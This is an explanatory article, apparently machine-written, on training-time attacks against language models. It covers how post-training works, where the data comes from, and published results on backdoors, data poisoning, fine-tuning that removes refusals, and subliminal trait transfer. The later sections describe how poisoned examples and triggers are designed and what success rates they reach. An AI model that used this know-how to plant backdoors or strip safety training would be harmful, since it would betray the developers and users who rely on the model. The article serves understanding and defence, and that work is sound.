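# Training-time attacks on language models: poisoned fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, and the access and compute they need

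## How language models are fine-tuned and who supplies the data

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the text and on the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it in several rounds, known together as post-training, to turn the text predictor into an assistant, a solver of maths problems or an agent that types commands into a computer. Much of the training data comes from outside the developer's staff. Attackers can exploit this dependence through data poisoning, which means planting corrupt examples in a training set.

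Few developers publish their training data. The fullest account of a recent pipeline is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes models of 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The institute released the training data and a copy of the parameters after each stage. Frontier models are far larger and their makers disclose far less, so Olmo 3 is better evidence of how the stages work than of the proportions used in a commercial laboratory. Its stages are pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, in that order. This sequence is common but not universal. *Represented but misread* (2026) covers several open models, including Apertus 1.5, where reinforcement learning comes before preference training, and an Olmo 3 variant that goes from pretraining to reinforcement learning without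 supervised fine-tuning.

### Pretraining

In pretraining, each example is a document. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the document's own text supplies the correct one. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and 4.6 if it was 0.01. For every parameter, the program works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. Every later stage changes the parameters in the same way, but the quantity that the steps lower or raise is different.

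Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering it, so a question may be as likely to be followed by a second question as by a reply (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Ettinger and colleagues follow pretraining with two shorter stages. The first, midtraining, uses 100 billion tokens heavy in maths and code, and the second trains the model to handle long documents. They deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data, so the model is trained on some data that resembles fine-tuning data before fine-tuning begins.

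### Supervised fine-tuning

An example for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a prompt together with the response the model should give. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write the loss as

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the demonstrated response, $D$ is the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters, assigns to the whole response given the prompt. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is therefore a sum over tokens, and every token in the demonstrated response contributes to the parameter update.

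SFT raises the probability of whatever response the training data contains. The formula doesn't measure whether that response is true, helpful or safe, so any judgement about quality has to happen earlier, when someone chooses the data.

### Preference training: reward models, RLHF and DPO

People often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write a good one. A preference example records such a judgement: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Its loss is

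$$L_{\text{RM}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\left[-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

where $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score, $\theta$ the reward model's own parameters, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the two responses score the same, $\sigma$ gives 0.5; if the preferred one leads by 2, it gives 0.88. The output is the predicted chance that the judge would choose $y^+$, and the loss falls as that prediction comes to match the recorded choices. Only differences between scores count, so adding ten to all of them changes nothing.

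*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Labellers were asked to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so one careless or dishonest ranking can corrupt many of them.

The reward model then trains the language model. The objective, which training now tries to make as large as possible, is

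$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{sft}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$X$ is a collection of prompts, and $y$ is now a rollout, a response sampled from the model during training. The first term is the average score of the model's rollouts. The second penalises the model for moving away from its starting point $\pi_{\text{sft}}$, the model that SFT produced. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{sft}}(y \mid x)]$ over the model's own rollouts. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they differ more. The number $\beta$ sets how much the score must rise to offset a given amount of movement. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates the quality of a response, and optimising a language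 model hard enough against it will produce responses that score well without being good.

The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It samples rollouts, scores them, and makes the tokens in rollouts that score better than expected more probable, limiting the size of each update. Another network, the critic, estimates the expected score. In production, developers rarely run the whole procedure just once. They keep collecting preferences and revising the reward model, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats RLHF as a continuing process.

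Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs and dispenses with the reward model. It works from the gain of each response, which measures on a logarithmic scale how much more probable the response has become since SFT:

$$g(y) = \log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)$$

With $\beta$ as before, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\left[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y^+) - g(y^-)]\big)\right]$$

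and it falls when the preferred response gains on the rejected one. The formula comes out of the RLHF objective by algebra. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises that objective is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is a number, the same for every response to a prompt, that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{sft}}(y\mid x)] + \beta\log Z(x)$. Put that into the reward-model loss and the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, because the loss contains only a difference between two responses to the same prompt. What remains is DPO.

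*Large Language Models* (2026) notes that DPO also saves compute because it needs no fresh answers during training. An attacker who writes a preference pair for DPO supplies text whose probability the training step changes directly, whereas a pair written for RLHF influences the language model only through whatever general pattern the reward model extracts from it.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and GRPO

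In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), each example pairs a prompt with a reference answer, a set of software tests or a list of constraints for checking the response. The example doesn't include a response, so the model generates its own, and a program called a verifier sets the reward. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) contrasts this with RLHF, which uses a learned reward model. Olmo 3's maths verifier cleans up the answer, compares it with the reference and returns 1 or 0. For code, the developers run the model's program against test cases.

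The name is no longer quite accurate, because Ettinger and colleagues also use this stage for general chat, where no program can check the result. Another language model, Qwen3 32B, scores the chat responses between 0 and 1. Chat prompts make up about a fifth of their reinforcement learning set for Olmo 3 Think, the variant that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

The common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For one prompt the model produces a group of $G$ rollouts, $y_1$ to $y_G$, which receive rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. In the simple form that Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, use, each rollout then has an advantage

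$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training minimises $-\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i \log \pi(y_i\mid x)$, which makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less so. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The group's own average does the work of PPO's critic, which, as *WildTrace* (2026) notes, GRPO eliminates.

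If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the parameters do not change, so Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. They also do not divide by the standard deviation, because doing so gives too much weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. To allow larger changes to the model, they drop the KL penalty, which was standard in RLHF. They describe dropping it as common practice and report no loss of stability.

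A supplier of RLVR tasks provides the answer key but doesn't write the model's responses. The verifier scores rollouts against that key, so if the key is wrong, the verifier rewards the wrong rollouts. GRPO can still only amplify behaviour that already appears in some of the rollouts.

### Low-rank adapters

All these methods determine which way to move the parameters, but not how many to move. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, and the training program has to keep extra numbers in memory for each one. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

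Most of a model's parameters sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA computes with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is a small number, often between 8 and 64. (Implementations usually multiply $BA$ by a constant as well.) With $W$ at 4,096 by 4,096 and $r = 16$, the matrix has 16.8 million entries and the two additions together have 131,072, or 0.8% of that. $B$ starts out as all zeros, so the adapted model begins exactly where the original stood. Training then changes $A$ and $B$ by any of the losses above.

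The pair of small matrices is called the adapter. Its owner can publish it as a separate file, which anyone with the same base model can load, or permanently add $BA$ into $W$, which leaves no separate file. LoRA greatly reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning, but it also adds adapters to the files that people download from strangers.

### Who supplies the data

In 2022, post-training data came mostly from people. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test. The contractors wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked responses to 33,000. Most prompts came from users of OpenAI's test interface, with a cap of 200 per user. This small amount of data had a large effect, as labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion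 parameters. The contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so honest disagreement would make a dishonest labeller somewhat harder to detect.

By 2025, other language models rather than people wrote most of the fine-tuning data, at least for Olmo 3. The figures below, from Ettinger and colleagues, are for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think.

| Stage | Amount of data | Source of the documents or prompts | Source of the responses and judgements |
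|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | Web pages (76.1%), academic PDFs (13.6%), code from GitHub (6.9%), maths pages and other text | None needed |
| SFT | 2.27 million examples | Public datasets, including logs of real users' chats | Mainly the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs | Public datasets | Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response, the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one |
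| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | Public sets of maths, coding, instruction and chat tasks | The model in training responds; programs or Qwen3 32B score |

The developers assumed that the stronger model's response in each of those DPO pairs was the better one, without anyone comparing the two responses. They filtered the preferred responses but not the rejected ones, because they thought a bad response makes a useful contrast.

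Olmo 3 Instruct, the conversational variant, used a different mixture. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 pairs built on the same assumption that the stronger model's response is better, 125,000 pairs judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and 10,000 longer conversations. The 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone gave a lower rate than training on the first set alone, so the source of the pairs affected a trait of the finished model even though no one was attacking the pipeline.

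Anyone who can publish a web page could supply pretraining data, though most pages are excluded. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and had 9.7 billion left after filtering and removing duplicates. They then repeated the pages that an automatic classifier rated highest, up to seven times, which gave those pages more weight in training.

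Reinforcement learning depends on people who write problems and ways to check the answers. Olmo 3 used problem sets published by academic groups and by companies such as NVIDIA and Prime Intellect. Tasks for agents also include a working environment. For example, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained a command-line agent on public tasks with checkable shell commands. Providers of chat products can also turn users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into preference data.

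Researchers disagree about how exposed post-training data is to poisoning. Hu and colleagues contrast the uncurated web with post-training data that is "usually privately curated and safe". Sanderson and colleagues say post-training data often comes from third parties whose integrity developers cannot fully verify. Olmo 3 fits the second description better, because its developers curated their data carefully but drew it largely from other people's prompts and other models' answers. A closed laboratory may write more of its own data, but outsiders have little way to check.

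### Training a model and running it

Running a model, or inference, uses its weights without changing them. The network computes probabilities from a prompt, and a program samples tokens one at a time. The prompt can still alter behaviour a great deal. A few worked examples at the top of a conversation may be enough to get a model to do a new task, which is called in-context learning. *Large Language Models* explains that in-context learning, unlike instruction tuning, does not change the weights. The effect therefore disappears when the examples are removed. Products with a "memory" usually work in the same way, with software that stores notes as text and inserts them into later prompts.

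A change to a model's parameters is present in every conversation with that copy of the model, and with any copy made from it, whatever the prompt contains. Reinforcement learning runs the model to collect rollouts and then updates the parameters, but only the update changes the model. An ordinary conversation can change the parameters only if someone later adds it, or a rating of it, to a training set, as OpenAI did with prompts from its test interface.

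## What counts as a training-time attack

A training-time attack changes a model's parameters, either before the model goes into use or between uses. An inference-time attack works through the model's inputs and does not change the parameters. To tell them apart, an investigator can remove everything the attacker wrote from the model's context (the text it is processing) while keeping the parameters the same. If the harmful behaviour remains, it came from a training-time attack.

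Training a model not to refuse counts as a training-time attack, because the model will then comply with a plainly worded request from anybody. A jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get a model past its safety training, does not count, because without that prompt the model refuses as it did before. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes much the same distinction between attacks on the training stage and attacks on a deployed model.

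### Why a backdoor passes the test

A backdoor counts as a training-time attack even though its behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, which the attacker may type. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The link between the trigger and the switch is in the model's parameters, not in the trigger, and it remains there when the trigger is absent.

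For backdoors, the test is easier to run in reverse, by keeping the prompt, including the trigger, and swapping in the parameters of a model that had no poisoned training. That model should not change language. A jailbreak, by contrast, works on an untampered model because its author wrote it for one.

The attacker does not have to supply the trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also reruns many published attacks, describes an attack called virtual prompt injection. The attacker chooses a topic and an instruction, then poisons the training data so that whenever the topic comes up, the model behaves as if the instruction were in the prompt. Ordinary users activate the backdoor by asking about the topic.

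When a backdoor's trigger is a topic, the attacker needs to control only some of the training data, not the test inputs. This makes one of NIST's statements too narrow for language models. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test inputs, but they are describing predictive systems such as image classifiers, where the attacker has to add a pattern to the image.

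### Four kinds of attack

Training-time attacks fall into four kinds, based on who runs the training (the attacker or a developer who doesn't know about the attack) and whether the behaviour depends on a trigger or is general. Each example in the table is harmless.

| | Behaviour depends on a trigger | Behaviour is general |
|---|---|---|
| **Data poisoning** (an unwitting developer runs the training) | After a certain phrase, the model switches from English to German | The model works a brand name into answers on any subject |
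| **Attacker-run fine-tuning** | The model answers a secret phrase with a fixed code word | The model swears on request, which the original declined to do |

The brand-name example comes from AutoPoison, an attack by Shu and colleagues that Li and colleagues reran on three small models. When 10% of the 52,000 training examples were poisoned, the models mentioned the brand in only 4.0% to 7.4% of their answers to ordinary instructions. The same method worked better at making the models refuse ordinary instructions, which they did 24% to 27% of the time.

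The technique in the code-word example has a legitimate use. With the LoRA-FP method, a model's owner trains a secret phrase and response into an adapter, which can then mark other models of the same architecture as the owner's property. An attacker could use the same mechanism to plant a backdoor in a model and pass it on.

The swearing example is a mild case of the most common general attack, which removes a model's safety training. An attacker who does this often wants the model for personal use and has no need to hide the change. A trigger is more useful when someone else will inspect the model, because tests that don't include the trigger will show nothing wrong.

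An attack planned as a backdoor can also turn out to be general, meaning that it changes the model's behavior even without the trigger. Li and colleagues reran BadAgent, an attack on agents that issue operating-system commands, with half of the training examples poisoned. All five models ran the attacker's command every time the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the smallest model ran it on 5% of inputs and the other four on 70% to 100%.

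### Where the two classifications differ

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. They also sort attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal: making the system unavailable, making it produce what the attacker wants, extracting private information, or getting around restrictions on its use.

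Li and colleagues classify attacks mainly by the second question, whether an attack needs a trigger. They separate trigger backdoors from "safety alignment drift", in which the model departs significantly from its original safety policy without a trigger. Drift includes refusing too much as well as too little. The survey also groups attacks by whether they enter before, during or after fine-tuning.

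The two works disagree most about fine-tuning services, where a customer uploads examples and the provider trains the model. Vassilev and colleagues count access to such a service as "model control", along with possession of downloadable weights. Li and colleagues put it in its own category, because the customer can only upload data and observe the model's output. Li and colleagues' category describes the customer's position more accurately, which matters when judging whether an attacker needs access to the parameters.

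They also differ in scope. NIST's taxonomy includes poisoned pretraining data, while the survey mostly leaves it out on the grounds that it takes different resources and capabilities. Pretraining poisoning counts here because it passes the test, even though the attacker doesn't alter the fine-tuning data.

NIST has a separate class for targeted poisoning, which its glossary defines as changing a model's prediction on a small number of chosen samples. For language models, this is hard to distinguish from a backdoor. One of NIST's examples of targeted poisoning is a model that summarises badly when a query contains a particular trigger word, which is a backdoor by the definition used here.

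Sources also disagree about direct editing of the weights. BadEdit, which Li and colleagues also reran, calculates a change to a few of the model's matrices and writes it in without a training run. In *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) class parameter tampering as a "model attack", separate from poisoning, and say that such attacks typically target models that have already been trained. NIST would call weight editing model poisoning and place it in the training stage. Weight editing passes the test, so it belongs with training-time attacks, although "training-time" describes it poorly.

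### What the attacker wants, and how researchers measure it

An attacker who plants a backdoor usually wants the behaviour to appear when the trigger is present, the model to behave normally otherwise, and the backdoor to persist through later changes, such as further fine-tuning or safety repairs. Researchers rarely pursue all three goals in one study. An attacker who just wants to remove refusals from a private copy may care only about getting answers.

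Souly and colleagues use three metrics for the first two goals. Let $b(x)$ be 1 if the model shows the target behaviour on input $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{ASR} = \underset{x \in T}{\text{mean}}\; b(x), \qquad \text{CA} = 1 - \underset{x \in C}{\text{mean}}\; b(x), \qquad \text{NTA} = 1 - \underset{x \in N}{\text{mean}}\; b(x)$$

where $T$ is a set of inputs with the trigger, $C$ a set of clean inputs without it, and $N$ a set of inputs with a near-trigger, a string that looks similar but isn't the trigger. ASR is the attack success rate, CA is clean accuracy and NTA is near-trigger accuracy. All three run from 0 to 1, and the attacker wants all of them high.

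Suppose a tester runs 200 inputs of each type on the German-switching model. It switches to German on 190 of the triggered inputs, 2 of the clean ones and 60 of the near-triggers. ASR is 0.95 and clean accuracy is 0.99, but near-trigger accuracy is only 0.70. The model has learned a looser pattern than the attacker intended, so users are more likely to set off the backdoor by accident. The tester would have missed this by measuring only ASR and clean accuracy.

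Persistence has no formula of its own. Researchers usually train the model further and measure ASR again.

Papers define these metrics differently. For Souly and colleagues, clean accuracy is only the share of clean inputs that don't trigger the planted behaviour. For Li and colleagues, it is the share of clean inputs that the model answers correctly, and they report unwanted activations separately as "clean ASR", which is one minus Souly and colleagues' clean accuracy. The difference matters in the BadAgent results, where the models that ran the attacker's command on most clean inputs also scored 100% for following the user's instructions on clean inputs, so a developer who checked only whether the agents did their job would have missed the unwanted activations.

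Attack success rate (ASR) needs a baseline because a sentiment classifier that answers "negative" half the time would appear to have a 50% success rate for a backdoor that targets "negative", even if it had no backdoor. For classification tasks, Li and colleagues therefore count only inputs that the model originally classified correctly and did not already assign the target label.

For attacks on safety training, the survey defines attack success rate (ASR) as one minus the refusal rate, and detects refusals by matching phrases such as "I cannot". Three models without safety training scored 94% to 100% after one attack, but they had refused almost nothing before it. Phrase matching also doesn't show whether a reply that isn't a refusal is harmful, so some of the survey's experiments also use a classifier to judge the content.

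It also matters whether the behaviour is the one the attacker intended. Li and colleagues reran virtual prompt injection with 1% of the training data poisoned. In one version, the model was supposed to add a harmless line of code to answers about Python. It did so in 64.5% to 71.5% of those answers and at most 1.5% of answers on comparable topics, which served as near-triggers.

The other version was meant to make the models negative about a politician. None of the answers about him were negative, and about 70% were positive. Li and colleagues suggest that the model they used to write the poisoned examples, or the one that judged the answers, may explain the reversal. They still count this as an attack success rate (ASR) of about 70%. ASR usually means the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended, which here was zero.

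### Hard cases

**A poisoned document in a retrieval collection.** Many products search a collection of documents and paste the relevant ones into the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who adds a false document to the collection can control the answers to certain questions. Researchers often call this knowledge-base poisoning, but it fails the test for a training-time attack because the false answers stop once the document is removed. Vassilev and colleagues list it under indirect prompt injection, their term for attacks through material that a model processes while in use.

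The same document could become part of a training-time attack if a developer later trained on it. Boisvert and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues summarise, built such an attack. The attacker plants hidden markers in an environment where developers record agents at work, and the recordings then carry the behaviour the attacker wants into the fine-tuning data.

**A false entry in an agent's memory** can affect its behaviour for months, because saved notes go back into later prompts. This is still an inference-time attack, since deleting the entry ends the effect. How long an attack lasts therefore doesn't determine which kind it is. NIST's taxonomy mentions that agents may have memory but doesn't give attacks on it their own class. They would fit its definition of indirect prompt injection, which covers attacks through external resources that a model uses at inference time.

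**Malicious examples in the prompt** can, through in-context learning, cause bad behavior in a model, or even a response to a trigger that looks like a backdoor. The behavior disappears when the examples are removed, so this too is an inference-time attack. Li and colleagues exclude such attacks from their survey but note that the benchmark ELBA-Bench has a category for attacks without fine-tuning, so a benchmark score for "attacks" may not involve training at all.

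**A downloaded adapter with a backdoor** counts as a training-time attack because an adapter consists of parameters, even if the developer who downloads it does no training and handles no poisoned data. Unloading the adapter removes the backdoor, but this also changes the model's parameters, not its context. The attacker ran the training and the behaviour has a trigger, so this is attacker-run fine-tuning with a backdoor. In NIST's terms, it is model poisoning through the supply chain.

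**Harmless fine-tuning that weakens refusals.** Li and colleagues report that Qi and colleagues found a model's safety can deteriorate markedly after fine-tuning on instruction data that looks benign. The change is in the parameters, and editing the prompt will not undo it, but it is not an attack if nobody intended it. Li and colleagues would call it safety alignment drift, and their definition of a fine-tuning attack requires an attacker. Vassilev and colleagues also exclude failures that occur without an adversary.

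An attacker can cause the same result on purpose. Li and colleagues reran an attack by Xie and colleagues that trains a model on ten harmless questions with harmless answers. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, refused 74% of 50 harmful requests before the attack and 6% after it. Someone with only the finished model and its training data might be unable to tell whether the person who trained it was malicious or careless.

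## Poisoning supervised fine-tuning data

### How a few examples create a backdoor

An attacker can use ordinary-looking supervised fine-tuning examples to plant a backdoor. Suppose the attacker wants a model to answer in German whenever the user gives the name Michael. Each poisoned example pairs an English question from Michael with a sensible answer in German. The developer unknowingly mixes these with many more clean examples, in which other users' English questions get English answers.

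A toy model of one decision, whether to begin the answer in German, shows why the behaviour becomes tied to the name. Let the probability of German be

$$p = \sigma(b + w\,t)$$

where $t$ is 1 if the name is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, $w$ is the weight on the name, and $b$ covers everything the prompts have in common. Before fine-tuning, let $b = -5$ and $w = 0$, so that $p$ is 0.7% whoever is asking.

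On a poisoned example the loss is $-\log p$, and a training step raises both $b$ and $w$ in proportion to $1-p$, which is 0.993 at the start. On a clean example the step lowers $b$ in proportion to $p$, which starts at 0.007, and does not change $w$ because $t$ is 0. One poisoned example therefore moves the model about 150 times as far as one clean example at first. As $b$ rises, German becomes more likely for everyone, so the loss on the clean examples increases and they push $b$ back down, but nothing lowers $w$. If training ends near $b = -5$ and $w = 8$, the probability of German is 95% for Michael and 0.7% for everyone else.

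Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used a linear model of this kind to choose the poisoned examples in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. In their version, the step is also proportional to the number of times the trigger phrase occurs, so the strongest examples repeat the phrase and carry a label to which the model currently assigns a low probability.

A real language model has no single weight for a name, and it can learn to respond to any feature that separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones. It also needs time to learn the poisoned behavior. In one of Wan and colleagues' attacks, the success rate was 21.4% after two passes through the data and 92.8% after ten, while accuracy on ordinary inputs rose much sooner.

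### The attacks of 2023

Wan and colleagues fine-tuned versions of T5, a Google model, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. Their main experiment used about 5,000 examples from ten datasets on sentiment and toxicity, and they put 20 to 400 poisoned examples into five of the ten. They aimed to make the model classify any text containing the trigger phrase "James Bond" as positive. They then inserted the phrase into negative texts from 13 tasks that the model had not been trained on.

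With 100 mislabelled examples, the model classified 92.8% of those texts as positive. Correctly labelled examples, which a human checker would pass, were less effective, with 100 of them giving 55.6% and 400 giving 77.6%. The paper's abstract describes giving phrases negative polarity, but most of its tests gave them positive polarity. The one negative test reached 81%.

In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task when the phrase appeared. The number of tasks poisoned mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. With 756 poisoned examples in two tasks, performance on inputs containing the phrase fell by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 points for a model trained without poison. With the same number spread over 36 tasks, it fell by 43 to 46 points. Larger models were easier to poison in the first experiment, but the largest model was the hardest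 to poison in the second.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, changed only the instruction that tells the model what to do, leaving the texts and labels as they were. To write a new instruction, they showed ChatGPT six examples with the labels reversed and asked for the instruction most likely to have produced them. They then used it as the trigger, attaching it to as little as 1% of the training examples, all of which already had the label the attacker wanted. The attack success rate averaged 95.4% across four classification datasets, though it was 88.5% on one of them, a set of tweets labelled by emotion. The best method that altered the texts instead averaged 46.0%. Xu and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models are influenced more by instructions than by the material they apply to. Replacing the instruction with an irrelevant sentence about applying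 for a PhD still gave an average success rate of 80.4%.

These attacks targeted classifiers or made the model break down. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (Shu et al., 2023) introduced AutoPoison, which targets open-ended answers and uses no trigger. The attacker takes an ordinary question, adds a request to, for example, mention a certain brand, and sends both to another language model. The poisoned example pairs that model's answer with the original question alone, so fine-tuning teaches the target model to behave as if the request were always there.

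Because a language model writes the answers, they read naturally. The brand-name answers had a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of 4.86, compared with 7.38 for answers with the brand pasted in by hand and 3.90 for clean ones. Shu and colleagues poisoned 1% to 10% of the training data, and larger models in the OPT family mentioned the brand more often. Llama 2 was less affected than the older Llama when the poison rate was 5% or less. The modest rates in Li and colleagues' rerun suggest that hiding the attack is easier than making it strong.

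Virtual prompt injection also hides an instruction, but makes it depend on a topic. The poisoned examples have to teach the model both the missing instruction and which questions fall under the topic. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) tested instructions to express a sentiment towards a topic and to insert a piece of code, on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. According to its limitations section, a more complicated instruction or a vaguer topic should be harder to teach, but the experiments did not vary these systematically. The mixed results of Li and colleagues' rerun are consistent with that caution.

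### New triggers and poisoned tasks

Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, searched for a better trigger by computing which tokens would most raise the probability of the attacker's response. This requires the model's losses and gradients, which is more access than the 2023 attacks needed. With 40 poisoned examples, 1% of the data, the trigger cut a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model's accuracy on negative film reviews from 94.5% to 8.0%. Using the meaningless string "cf" as the trigger had no effect on that model, but on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 it did more damage than the computed trigger.

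A trigger can be an emotional style rather than a fixed phrase. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 364 of about 36,400 instructions in a chosen style, such as angry impatience, and paired them with the attacker's response. They report success rates above 98.25% on four models. The trigger is hard to search for because the prompts that contain it need not share any words. But the attacker has less control over when it fires, since any user who writes in that style may set it off.

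*PoisonForge*, a benchmark from May 2026, tests whether poisoned data can make a model work a chosen year, animal, place or person's name into its answers to one kind of request, such as writing a poem from a title, while behaving normally otherwise. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) call this attack trigger-free because it needs no special phrase, although the task itself acts as a trigger. Each training set had 10 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean examples from 20 other tasks. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

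The average success rate on poems was 38.8%. With the settings that suited the attack best, the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models, but the average is a better guide to what an attacker could expect without trying many versions first. The chosen word appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks. On two story-writing tasks, the average success rate was lower, at 22.0% and 12.3%.

The way the attacker wrote the ten examples mattered far more than the size of the model. Mentioning a fixed word five times in each example gave 57.7%, compared with 26.0% for one mention. Sun and colleagues also tried categories, where any member counted. Ten examples containing seven different years taught the models to use years in general. The models produced 39 different years on average, and 82% of the years in their answers had not appeared in those examples. Names of people did not generalise this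 way, and the models mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen most often.

Two features of the design probably favour the attacker. None of the clean examples came from the poisoned task, so no ordinary poems contradicted the ten poisoned ones. And some poems would mention birds, one of the target words, without any poisoning. (The check that found no mentions before fine-tuning covered only the other tasks.)

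The training method also made a large difference. The average was 43.1% with low-rank adapters and 4.7% when the developer updated every parameter. Sun and colleagues think full fine-tuning dilutes the signal, but they also used a learning rate ten times lower for it, so the comparison doesn't show that adapters are the cause.

### Subliminal learning

The attacks described so far all leave something in the data that a reader could in principle find, such as a wrong label, an odd instruction or too many mentions of a brand. Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that contains no such sign, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. A researcher tells a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and has it continue lists of random numbers. A student model then trains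 on those lists, which do not mention cats. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats, and may answer with cat puns.

A few tokens partly explain the effect. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) recounts that teachers with different traits would choose the same next token almost everywhere in the lists. The signal is mainly at the rare positions where they would choose differently, and leaving those positions out of training removes most of the effect.

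*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation for why a student trained on slightly unusual numbers comes to favor cats in its answers. In this account, the teacher's instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's activations, the values it computes internally while processing text. The vector changes what the teacher says about animals and slightly changes which numbers it picks. By learning to imitate these numbers, the student acquires a similar vector, which changes its answers about animals too.

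If this explanation is right, a preference should not transfer between unrelated models, because a vector that represents "cats" in one would have no particular meaning in the other. It did not transfer in tests with Qwen and OLMo models. Qwen students trained on lists from an OLMo teacher with a preference for tigers named the tiger 2.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% before training. Preferences for dogs and cats did not transfer either, and swapping the roles of the two models produced no clear transfer.

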